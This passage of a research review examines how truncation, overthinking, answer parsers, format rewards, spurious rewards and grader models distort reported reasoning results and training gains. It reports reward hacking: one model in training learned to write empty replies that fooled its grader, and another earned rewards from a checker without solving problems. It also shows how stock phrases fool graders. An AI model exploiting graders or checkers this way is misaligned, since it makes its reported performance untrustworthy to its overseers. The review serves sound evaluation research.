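| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1 | 94.9 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which gave up most often, are the two models whose traces Shojaee and colleagues studied most closely. Lawsen was therefore at least partly right about these models. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only replies that listed moves in the requested format, so their figures for the first wrong move may leave out many replies in which the model gave up. They don't say how many replies this filter removed when they describe it.

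A model that gives up might also have failed if it had tried. But Igbinedion and colleagues found that training on successful traces without such statements cut the behavior by more than half, which suggests it is partly a habit.

They also found that models overestimated their token use by 24% when showing this behavior and underestimated it by 19% otherwise. They suggest that the overestimates cause models to give up. But they asked for each estimate after the model had finished, so a model that had just complained about the length may have given a high estimate to match its complaint.

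Some models get stuck in a loop. *Circular Reasoning*, a 2026 study, shows a 32-billion-parameter model repeating one sentence while working on an 18-disk variant of the puzzle, changing only the opening from "Alternatively" to "Wait". Such a response can be truncated when it reaches the length limit, but raising the limit would only prolong the loop.

### Results from newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They still found that accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell sharply beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

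They take the sharpness of the fall as a sign that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, since real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually. But they also give the formula for accumulating errors, which predicts a sharp fall for any model that makes occasional mistakes. So we can't tell from the shape of the curve how the models reason. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results don't show where today's models would fail.

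### Right answers that later reasoning overturns

A model can also fail because it doesn't stop when it should. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often a model could have given the right answer partway through its reasoning but got the question wrong in the end. They call this harmful overthinking. Their method had four steps:

1. The model wrote a full trace, and the researchers split it into steps at the line breaks.
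2. They cut the trace after every step, and also before the first one.
3. At each cut, they added "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem." and the start of an answer line, which the model had to complete.
4. A second model extracted each answer, and the researchers compared it with the reference.

The table gives percentages for two language models on GPQA (a hard science exam) and AIME 2025. The third column shows the accuracy each model would have had if it had stopped at the first cut with a correct answer.

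| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped at first correct answer | Correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| InternS1, AIME | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

On AIME, Qwen3 wrote 373 steps on average, but the first correct answer came after about 30. No real system could stop there, because identifying that point requires the reference answer.

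Some of these early answers were probably lucky guesses. A trace with hundreds of steps gives the model hundreds of chances to hit the right option on a multiple-choice exam like GPQA. Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation because, in their main experiments on questions with images, models lost correct answers more often when they had to write their own answer (24%) than when they chose from a list (11%). But the two kinds of question may differ in difficulty. The AIME results are better evidence because the answers are whole numbers up to 999, which are hard to guess, but that test has only 30 problems.

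The measure can also count truncation as overthinking. A trace that hits the token limit without a final answer is classed as harmful overthinking if cutting it off at any earlier point gave the right answer.

To find out why models lost correct answers, a grader model compared the last correct point with the final trace in 4,842 cases from the image tests. It sorted the errors into three kinds:

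- **Visual errors:** the model misreads the image. One model correctly counted six bricks, then wrongly decided that two were missing on one side and changed its answer to five.
- **Logical errors:** the new answer doesn't follow from the reasoning. One model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, although its own explanation said that herring would increase.
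- **Calculation errors:** the model gets the arithmetic wrong. One trace went from 2x = 23° to x = 61°.

Calculation errors were not the most common kind for any model on any test. Logical errors made up to 71% of cases and visual errors up to 74%, depending on the model and the test.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. Caldarella and colleagues tried ending the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row. This cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. A model can move away from a correct answer and later return to it, so stopping early may end the reasoning while the answer is wrong.

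### Questions with a missing premise

Models also overthink questions that have no answer. The right reply to "Pens come in packs of 12. What do 60 pens cost?" is a short request for the price. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K questions. They recorded the length of the replies and how often each model pointed out the gap and declined to answer or asked for more information.

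| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, premise missing | Declined or asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5 |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7 |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are not reasoning models, wrote slightly less when the premise was missing. The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much, and all except o1 were less likely to decline.

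The reasoning models usually detected the problem. In 95.5% of its traces, DeepSeek R1 raised the possibility that the question was unsolvable, on average at about the second step. It then reread the question, guessed at what the user meant and, in most cases, gave an answer anyway. In those cases it abandoned a correct early conclusion, as models do in the traces that lose a correct answer.

Fan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning puts too little pressure on models to be brief, and that other models become wordy when trained on those models' traces. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on just 50 of DeepSeek R1's replies to unsolvable formulas. It then wrote much longer replies to school maths questions and less often declined to answer when a premise was missing.

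### Reasoning that continues in the reply

A reasoning model normally writes a marker when it has finished thinking, and then starts its reply. Some developers try to save tokens with early-exit methods, which insert that marker once the answer seems settled. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that models sometimes keep reasoning in the reply and later write a second marker of their own. They call this spurious CoT (chain of thought) termination.

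They tested two early-exit methods. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait" and ends the reasoning if the model is confident enough. DynaSoR prompts for one at regular intervals and ends the reasoning when the answers agree. The table shows how often a second marker appeared, as a percentage averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | DEER | DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
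| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3 | 28.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 |

In the full-reasoning runs, where the models ended their own thinking, no second marker appeared. The text before the second marker also looked like thinking. For R1-Distill-14B on AIME with DEER, it had a median length of 4,674 tokens and contained "Wait" 22 times, while the text after the marker had a median length of 463 tokens and no "Wait".

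Early exit can therefore save much less than it seems to. With DEER, QwQ-32B's thinking sections shrank by 44%, from 4,868 to 2,707 tokens, but its replies grew from 636 to 2,282, so the total fell by only 9%.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models gave too little attention to the inserted marker. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. When the researchers increased the attention weight on the marker in R1-Distill-14B with DEER, the rate of second markers fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and replies became about half as long. Increasing the weight on other nearby tokens did not have this effect.

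Two simpler fixes also worked without reducing accuracy. Inserting the marker twice lowered the rate to 4.4%, and adding a phrase before it to signal the move to an answer lowered the rate to 0.1%. Banning the second marker, however, made the replies longer and less accurate, so the second marker was only a symptom of the problem.

The extra reasoning can be useful. On the 99 MATH-500 questions where R1-Distill-14B had kept reasoning, increasing the weight on the marker lowered its accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. The early exit probably removed steps that the model still needed.

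This behavior can also spoil comparisons of a model with and without reasoning. When Koh and colleagues skipped QwQ-32B's thinking section, it wrote its own end marker in 60% of replies, which averaged 4,794 tokens. It scored 79.7%, compared with 83.1% with full thinking. QwQ-32B often reasoned in the reply instead, so the small gap doesn't show that it hardly needs to reason.

### Long prompts

Input length also matters. Igbinedion and colleagues cite several 2024 studies in which accuracy fell substantially when the length or structure of the surrounding text changed but the task stayed the same. Models sometimes skipped important steps, elaborated too much or stopped too soon. Those studies used older models, so the drop may differ in current ones.

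More worked examples may hurt performance in the same way. They seemed to in Castillo's tests of GPT-4o-mini, although the content of the examples could also have caused the drop. A cleaner test would keep the question and instructions fixed and vary only the amount of irrelevant text.

A long prompt can also cause truncation, because a model's context window has to hold both the prompt and the output. With a window of 128,000 tokens, a prompt of 100,000 leaves 28,000 for the output, which is too few for the 12-disk list. A long trace creates a similar problem even when the prompt is short, because the model has to read back everything it has written. By move 1,000 of a Tower of Hanoi solution, the list of moves takes up about 10,000 tokens.

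### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should state the token limit, whether thinking counts toward it, and the share of replies that reached it. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* reports a limit of 30,000 tokens and no truncation, so readers can rule truncation out. Evaluations should report the share separately for each model, format and level of difficulty, because an average can hide cases like Claude Haiku 4.5's JSON replies, 49% of which were cut off.

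It should also give accuracy both without the truncated replies and with them counted as wrong. In the earlier example, where 20 of 100 replies were truncated, these figures were 87.5% and 70%. If all 20 had finished, the score could have been from 70% to 90%. The 87.5% is probably too high, since harder questions tend to need longer traces and are more likely to be cut off. Rerunning the truncated questions with a higher limit would narrow the range.

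Researchers should separately count replies in which the model gave up, because these end normally and don't show up in the truncation rate. If researchers filter out badly formatted replies, they should report how many they removed. Studies of early exit should count the tokens in the reply as well as those in the thinking section. Researchers should also check that every puzzle has a solution before testing models on it, which a search program can do for small river crossings.

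## Training gains that come from learning the answer format

Developers also use parsers in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model trains on questions whose answers a program can check, mostly in maths and code. The model writes several traces for each question, a parser extracts the answer from each one, and a trace gets a reward if its answer matches the reference. Training then makes the rewarded traces more likely. If the parser misses correct answers in an unexpected format, the model learns to avoid that format.

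In 2025, researchers reported large gains in maths from training language models on a single problem, and even from training them with random rewards. Critics replied that the untrained models could have scored much higher, partly through better prompts and parsers.

### Accuracy rewards and format rewards

DeepSeek R1 made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) popular. Its forerunner, R1-Zero, was rewarded for both accuracy and format (*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, 2025). The prompt instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and the format reward encouraged it to follow this layout.

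A reward for accuracy alone also teaches format. R1-Zero trained with GRPO, a method that compares each reply with other replies to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers the pens question eight times. Six replies reach the correct answer, 15, but only four of them put it in a box, a typesetting command that many maths parsers look for. If the parser reads only the box, those four get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the boxed replies have an advantage of +1 and the rest have −1. The two correct replies without a box therefore get the same negative advantage as the two wrong ones.

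The same parser can make the model's test score rise for the same reason:

measured accuracy = share of problems solved × share of those answers the parser can read

A model that solves 60 of 100 problems but formats only 40 of those answers correctly scores 40%. If it learns to format all 60 correctly, it scores 60% without solving any more problems. The 20-point gain is useful to a developer whose software needs readable answers, but it doesn't measure any improvement in the model's maths.

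*PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that simple format rewards, added to the accuracy reward, often work best. A stricter rule could make training collapse early. It required fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, to stop the model from writing gibberish there.

### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

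One of their most effective problems is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model could already do almost all of it, and 57.8% of its answers were 12.7. The reference answer is 12.8, which is slightly less accurate. The model probably didn't learn much new maths from this problem.

To measure the effect of format, Wang and colleagues also rewarded any answer the parser could read, right or wrong. The table compares this reward with the usual one for correct answers.

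| Training | MATH-500 | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Sail problem, format reward | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Sail problem, accuracy reward | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 problems, format reward | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| 1,209 problems, accuracy reward | 73.6 | 35.9 |

With the sail problem, the format reward alone produced 80% of the gain on MATH-500 and two-thirds of the average gain. The accuracy reward added 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 on average. Training on some other problems improved scores by almost nothing beyond the gain from format. When Wang and colleagues reduced the sail problem to its last step, a cube root, and trained the model on that step with the accuracy reward, it scored 65.4% on MATH-500.

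Besides making existing answers readable, the format reward led the model to give correct answers more often. Wang and colleagues used a grader model to look for a correct answer anywhere in the reply, boxed or not. Before training, it found one in 35.8% of replies, almost exactly the parser's figure, so the parser had missed few correct answers. Late in training, it found one in 74.6%. About 40% of the untrained model's MATH-500 replies ended in repetition, and the reward probably taught it to stop repeating itself and finish.

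"Learning the format" can mean two things. A model may learn to put an answer it was already giving where the parser looks, as in the 60-problem example, or it may learn to reach an answer at all. The second is a real improvement in the replies, but it doesn't require the model to get better at maths.

### Random and incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward:

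- **Correct answer:** the usual reward.
- **Majority vote:** a reward for matching the untrained model's most common answer.
- **Incorrect answer:** a reward for matching a wrong answer that the model often gave.
- **Random:** a reward half the time, whatever the reply.
- **Format:** a reward for any reply with something in a box.

All five rewards raised Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500. Random rewards added 21.4 points, and rewards for correct answers added 29.1. The same rewards often failed on Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models, and only rewards for correct answers improved OLMo significantly. Shao and colleagues argued that training brings out abilities Qwen already has, not that random rewards teach it maths, and they warned against testing new methods on Qwen alone.

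### How the prompt changes the baseline

The size of a gain also depends on the starting score. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested untrained Qwen models with different prompt templates, the fixed text placed around a question. The R1 template has two pairs of tags, and the Qwen template asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer.

| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average of five tests | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average of five tests |
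|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Question only | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

Both Qwen models did best when they received only the question, without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained the models on questions followed directly by answers, which would make any template unfamiliar.

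Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller model with each template and with no template. Given a suitable set of questions, it reached an average of about 40% in every case. That was a gain of about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen template and 7 with no template. They conclude that the templates had destroyed some of the model's ability and that training rebuilt it.

This also makes the one-problem result look smaller. Wang and colleagues raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 36.0% to 73.6%, but the same model scored 61.8% without further training when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question. The two evaluations differ in other ways, but a better prompt seems to account for a large part of the gain.

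### The criticism of the baselines

In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the results in seven popular papers, including the two on single-problem training and spurious rewards, with official scores and standardized evaluations. Most of the papers had understated how well the models did before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly evaluated.

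Some of their comparison scores came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), in which Hochlehnert and colleagues found that small choices in an evaluation can change its results substantially. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, that study gives 64.3%, while Shao and colleagues started from 49.4%. The higher baseline would shrink the reported gains considerably:

| Reward | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
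|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Incorrect answer | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column assumes that the trained models would score the same in the better evaluation. Their scores might rise too, and Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without re-scoring the models before and after training. Their essay therefore shows that the size of the gains is uncertain, without establishing that they are zero.

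In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team replied that their results hold across several prompts. But they also found that adding page designers' meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the model's accuracy by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

### What format leaves unexplained

The format reward gave the smallest gain of the five, so learning to use the box can't fully explain the other gains. Shao and colleagues found that training with spurious rewards also made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write Python code more often as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its replies contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with spurious rewards, about 90% or more contained code.

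More frequent use of code accounts for only part of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. If replies with code had stayed as accurate as before, a model that used code every time would score 60.9%, which is 11.5 points above where it started.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can favour code because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to the lower limit of 0.72, but it cannot reach the upper limit of 1.08. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally, but the rule blocks some downward pushes and no upward ones, so common habits become more common.

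Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem with two equally good options. GRPO came to favour whichever option was already more likely, while an older method, REINFORCE, did not. By contrast, *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports significant gains without clipping. That study rewarded format and length, which are real signals, so it doesn't rule out clipping as the cause of gains when rewards are random.

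Memorization may also play a part. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen's training data included test problems, which would make gains on those tests unreliable. On AIME 2025, a test written after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) proposes an explanation for how spurious rewards can help even without memorized problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that a Llama model gained from spurious rewards on two reasoning tasks, although it almost never wrote code.

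Correct rewards are still useful under all of these explanations. They beat the format reward by 7.4 points in the sail experiment, and OLMo improved significantly only when trained with them.

Format may also affect comparisons that allow several attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. Trained models were ahead with one attempt, but their untrained versions overtook them when both had many. Suppose an untrained model always solves a problem but formats its answer correctly only two-thirds of the time. It would pass 67% of the time with one attempt and 96% with three. Format could therefore explain part of the trained models' lead with one attempt, but not why they fall behind with many.

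### Worked examples that teach a format

Worked examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without further training. Wang and colleagues gave the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the sail problem with a solution the model had written itself, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached after training on that problem. One problem about wind covers very little of the maths in MATH-500, so the example probably helped by showing the model how to lay out and finish an answer.

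Four official examples from Qwen's developers helped much less, raising the score to 59.2% and slightly lowering the average over six tests. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model also did worse with four worked examples than with the question alone. When a model already knows the methods, an example seems to help mainly by showing what form the reply should take, and an unsuitable example can lower the score. The smaller model still did better after training on the sail problem (72.8%) than when given it as an example (59.0%).

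Models can also ignore the format in the examples. The Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models, put five worked examples before each maths question. In the discussion *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes asked why a chat version of Qwen had such a different maths score from the base model. The leaderboard's staff replied that some chat models don't follow the examples and instead present answers the way they learned to in training, in a format the parser didn't recognize.

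### Re-scoring 3,751 models

Hugging Face eventually replaced the parser. The leaderboard's maths test has 1,324 hard problems, and the old parser required replies to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes errors at three stages:

1. **Finding the answer:** the old parser missed "So it's 1/9" and answers in a box.
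2. **Converting it to a mathematical expression:** it couldn't read "100%" or most intervals and matrices.
3. **Comparing it with the reference:** it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and also "k = 1" and "1".

The new parser, Math-Verify, is meant to handle all of these. Hugging Face used it to re-score all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. On average, each model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because they usually put their answers in a box.

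The gains differed between models, so the ranking changed a great deal. Nvidia's AceMath models took the top places in maths, followed almost entirely by models derived from Qwen. In the overall ranking, which includes other subjects, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

The new parser, Math-Verify, may also have faults. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the model's boxed answer is 41, but the table gives Math-Verify's reading as 4, which could be a misprint.

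### Better scores in other subjects

After training a model on maths, developers often test it in other subjects to see whether it has learned to reason more generally. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measures how much of the improvement comes from format. It compares released models with the base models they came from, keeping each pair's replies fixed and changing only the parser.

In one example, a question asks for a runner's average speed. The base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model puts B in a box. Both are right, but a parser that reads only boxes gives credit to the trained model alone. On 500 science questions of this kind, that parser showed a gain of 30.6 points. Lyu's own parser, which also reads answers stated in the text, showed 9.8. Lyu calls the difference the format gain and divides it by the reported gain:

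format share = (30.6 − 9.8) ÷ 30.6 = 68%

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with parsers from public code and 4.0 points with Lyu's parser, so format accounted for 82% of the gain. That share was 77% when language models read a sample of the replies in place of Lyu's parser.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* says that the project that produced these models rewarded only correctness. If so, the models learned to use the box without a format reward, as we would expect from the example with eight replies. On subjects outside maths, 26.6% of the base models' replies that Lyu's parser could read used a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. On free-form maths questions, both used a box at least 96% of the time, and the format gain was close to zero for parsers that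 read the box.

The 82% is not an estimate for published results, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some parsers to tests that the parsers' developers don't use them for. On the 500 science questions, a parser that also accepts letters in the text showed a gain of only 1.0 point, and one that looks for a line starting with "Answer:" showed a loss of 1.8 points. The format share may also depend on model size or training method. It was 2% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained differently, though the margin of error runs from about −19% to 20%.

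These doubts also apply to claims that training on a single problem helps in other subjects. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one maths problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A comparison like Lyu's would show how much of that improvement comes from better answers rather than better formatting.

### How often parsers reject correct answers

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs that assign rewards. Rule-based parsers rarely accept a wrong maths answer but often reject a right one. In an audit of 226,000 rejected replies, 38.5% were correct. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted 53.8% to 95.2% of the same set of rewritten correct answers. The choice of extraction method alone can change scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

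Errors like these affect training differently depending on whether the model can learn to exploit or avoid them. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. An error tied to the format is predictable, so a model can change its format to avoid it. Training can go much worse when the checker rewards the wrong thing. In an experiment with simple arithmetic, training with a checker that accepted any reply containing "python" lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the model learned to earn the reward without solving the problem. Grader models that supply the reward can have similar weaknesses.

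### Controls for format gains

Researchers who have kept a model's replies can re-score them with several parsers without repeating the training. Kurt's three scores for one set of outputs showed how much the choice of parser can change a result. To measure a gain, researchers need to run each parser on replies from both before and after training. If the gain is large with a strict parser and small with one that reads answers in any form, much of it probably comes from learning the answer format.

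Papers that report training gains should also report how often the parser finds no answer, separately for each model. If it finds none in 5% of the base model's replies, at most 5 points of the gain can come from answers that later became readable. This limit doesn't hold for parsers that take the last number in a reply, because they nearly always find one, even if it isn't the model's answer.

A format-only baseline takes more computing because researchers must train a second copy of the model, rewarding it for any readable answer, as Wang and colleagues did. They then subtract the copy's gain from the main model's gain to find how much rewarding correct answers added. Without this baseline, a researcher might credit the accuracy reward with teaching a model to stop repeating itself, which a format reward can also do.

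A fair comparison also requires testing the untrained model with a prompt and worked examples that suit it, and enough tokens to finish its answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the apparent gain was 7 points with one template and 32 with another. Testing more than one model family would help identify gains that depend on behavior specific to Qwen models.

A second parser can also be wrong. In a pilot test on a Llama model, Lyu's parser showed a 19-point loss because, after training, the model put its answers in places the parser didn't check. Researchers should read a sample of the replies themselves, particularly those on which the parsers disagree.

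## How grader models and human readers judge badly formed reasoning

Researchers often use grader models where a parser would miss correct replies. But graders sometimes accept replies that contain no answer, a mistake that a strict parser can't make. Researchers also ask graders and people to judge the reasoning itself, which is harder.

### Credit for empty replies

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report discovering this grading mistake when a training run collapsed. A grader model, Qwen2.5-72B, supplied the rewards. The model in training ended up writing replies of fewer than 30 tokens that announced a solution and then stopped. The grader kept marking these replies correct, so training reinforced them.

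The researchers then tested a range of graders on ten replies with no content. Some were stock phrases that open a solution, and others were blank or contained only punctuation. The questions came from five sets covering maths and general reasoning. The grader saw a question, the reference answer and one of the replies, and had to decide whether the reply agreed with the reference, so every "yes" was a false positive.

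| Grader | Average false-positive rate (%) | Highest rate for one reply on one question set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

Acceptance rates varied widely between the replies that were averaged. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted one stock opening 53.6% of the time but some other empty replies less than 1% of the time.

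One of the ten replies was nearly blank. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as correct on 57.7% of MATH problems, and GPT-4o did so on 35.9% of GSM8K problems. A reasoning model that runs out of tokens while still thinking leaves a similar reply, so an evaluation that relies on a grader could count some truncated replies as correct. A program can prevent this by marking blank replies wrong before they reach the grader.

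Normal checks of a grader's quality may not reveal the problem. On 500 ordinary replies, GPT-4o's verdicts matched human ones with a kappa of 0.90, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Letting the graders reason before their verdict did not reliably reduce false positives. Zhao and colleagues had two Qwen graders reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. The average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

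Removing the question from the prompt worked much better on maths. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Perhaps a grader that sees the question solves it, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and marks the reply correct because of that match. But on a set of general questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and graders often need the question to judge such answers.

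The researchers' main remedy was to train a grader on solution openings labelled as wrong answers. They took 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o-mini and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences resemble the opening of the template-filled pens trace, "To solve this problem, we need to find the total cost." After training on them and 160,000 ordinary grading examples, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 0.1% of the empty replies on average and 2.9% in the worst case. Its accuracy on VerifyBench, a test for graders, rose from 89.1% to 94.5%, about the same as GPT-4o's.

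Most of that improvement came from the ordinary examples. An earlier grader, the same model trained only on those examples, had an average rate of 1.1%. Its worst case was still 11.5%, so the added sentences mainly helped with the replies that were hardest to reject.

### Scores written before the reasons

A grader can also give its answer before its reasoning. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) includes a prompt that has GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rate explanations of maths and logic problems. The prompt asks for a list of all the scores, then a separate list of short explanations for them. A grader with no thinking section therefore has to produce every score before explaining any of them.

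In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) measured how scores changed with whether and where the grader's JSON output format asked for reasons. They collected 25 sets of dialogues written by a language model, all with problems such as repetition or contradictions. Graders rated each set from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The table shows the average ratings from two versions of GPT-4.

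| Format | June version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 3.13 | 6.74 |
| Score, then reasons | 3.26 | 7.69 |
| Reasons, then score | 5.34 | 7.54 |

With the June version, asking for reasons after the score barely changed it, much as reasoning after the answer rarely helped LaMDA. Asking for the reasons first raised the score by about two points. The reasons were similar in both orders, so a reader would see much the same criticism with a higher score when the reasons came first.

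The order hardly mattered with the November version. The effect also depended on the rest of the prompt, since the gaps shrank when Chen and colleagues removed some special rules for weighing the problems. They didn't compare the ratings with human ones, so the harsher scores may not be more accurate.

*Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), by contrast, found that graders did better on 85% of the metrics when they wrote their analysis before the rating. When they gave the rating first, it sometimes didn't match the reasons that followed.

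### Order in the graders of 2025 and 2026

For newer graders, the benefit of reasoning before giving a verdict depends on the model and the task. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether the scores a grader gave to two answers agreed with its choice when it compared them directly, which measures consistency but not accuracy. Most graders became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it first. On difficult comparisons, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B often got much worse, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed about the same or improved.

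Fact-checking is a similar task, because the model has to judge a claim and justify its verdict. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) reports accuracy for both orders:

| Model | Justification first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| LLaDA-8B | 89.0 | 86.2 |

The differences are small and vary in direction. The diffusion model LLaDA settled on its verdict within the first few steps, whichever order the prompt specified. The study suggests that the task was too easy for the order to matter.

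*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 13 graders of up to 14 billion parameters, which saw the question, a reference answer and the reply. It compared verdicts of at most 10 tokens with verdicts that followed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Eight of the 13 graders were more accurate with the quick verdict on maths, and eight were more accurate with reasoning on general questions. The largest gain was on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, where reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

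A grader that has the reference answer can often grade maths by comparing two numbers, which needs no working. The quick prompt also told graders to focus only on the final answer, and Laddha and colleagues scored the verdicts by whether that answer was right. Their study is about whether a grader should reason at all, so it doesn't show what happens when a grader gives a score and then explains it.

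As of late 2026, earlier text can still influence a grader's scores. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), graders read explanations that models had given for denying a request. They rated whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, and they rated the explanation's overall quality. When a grader called Luna rated quality right after answering the first question, its quality ratings separated explanations whose changes would get the request approved from the rest with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 when it rated quality without the first question. Answering the first question seems to have worked like a step of reasoning.

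### Verdicts read from the first token

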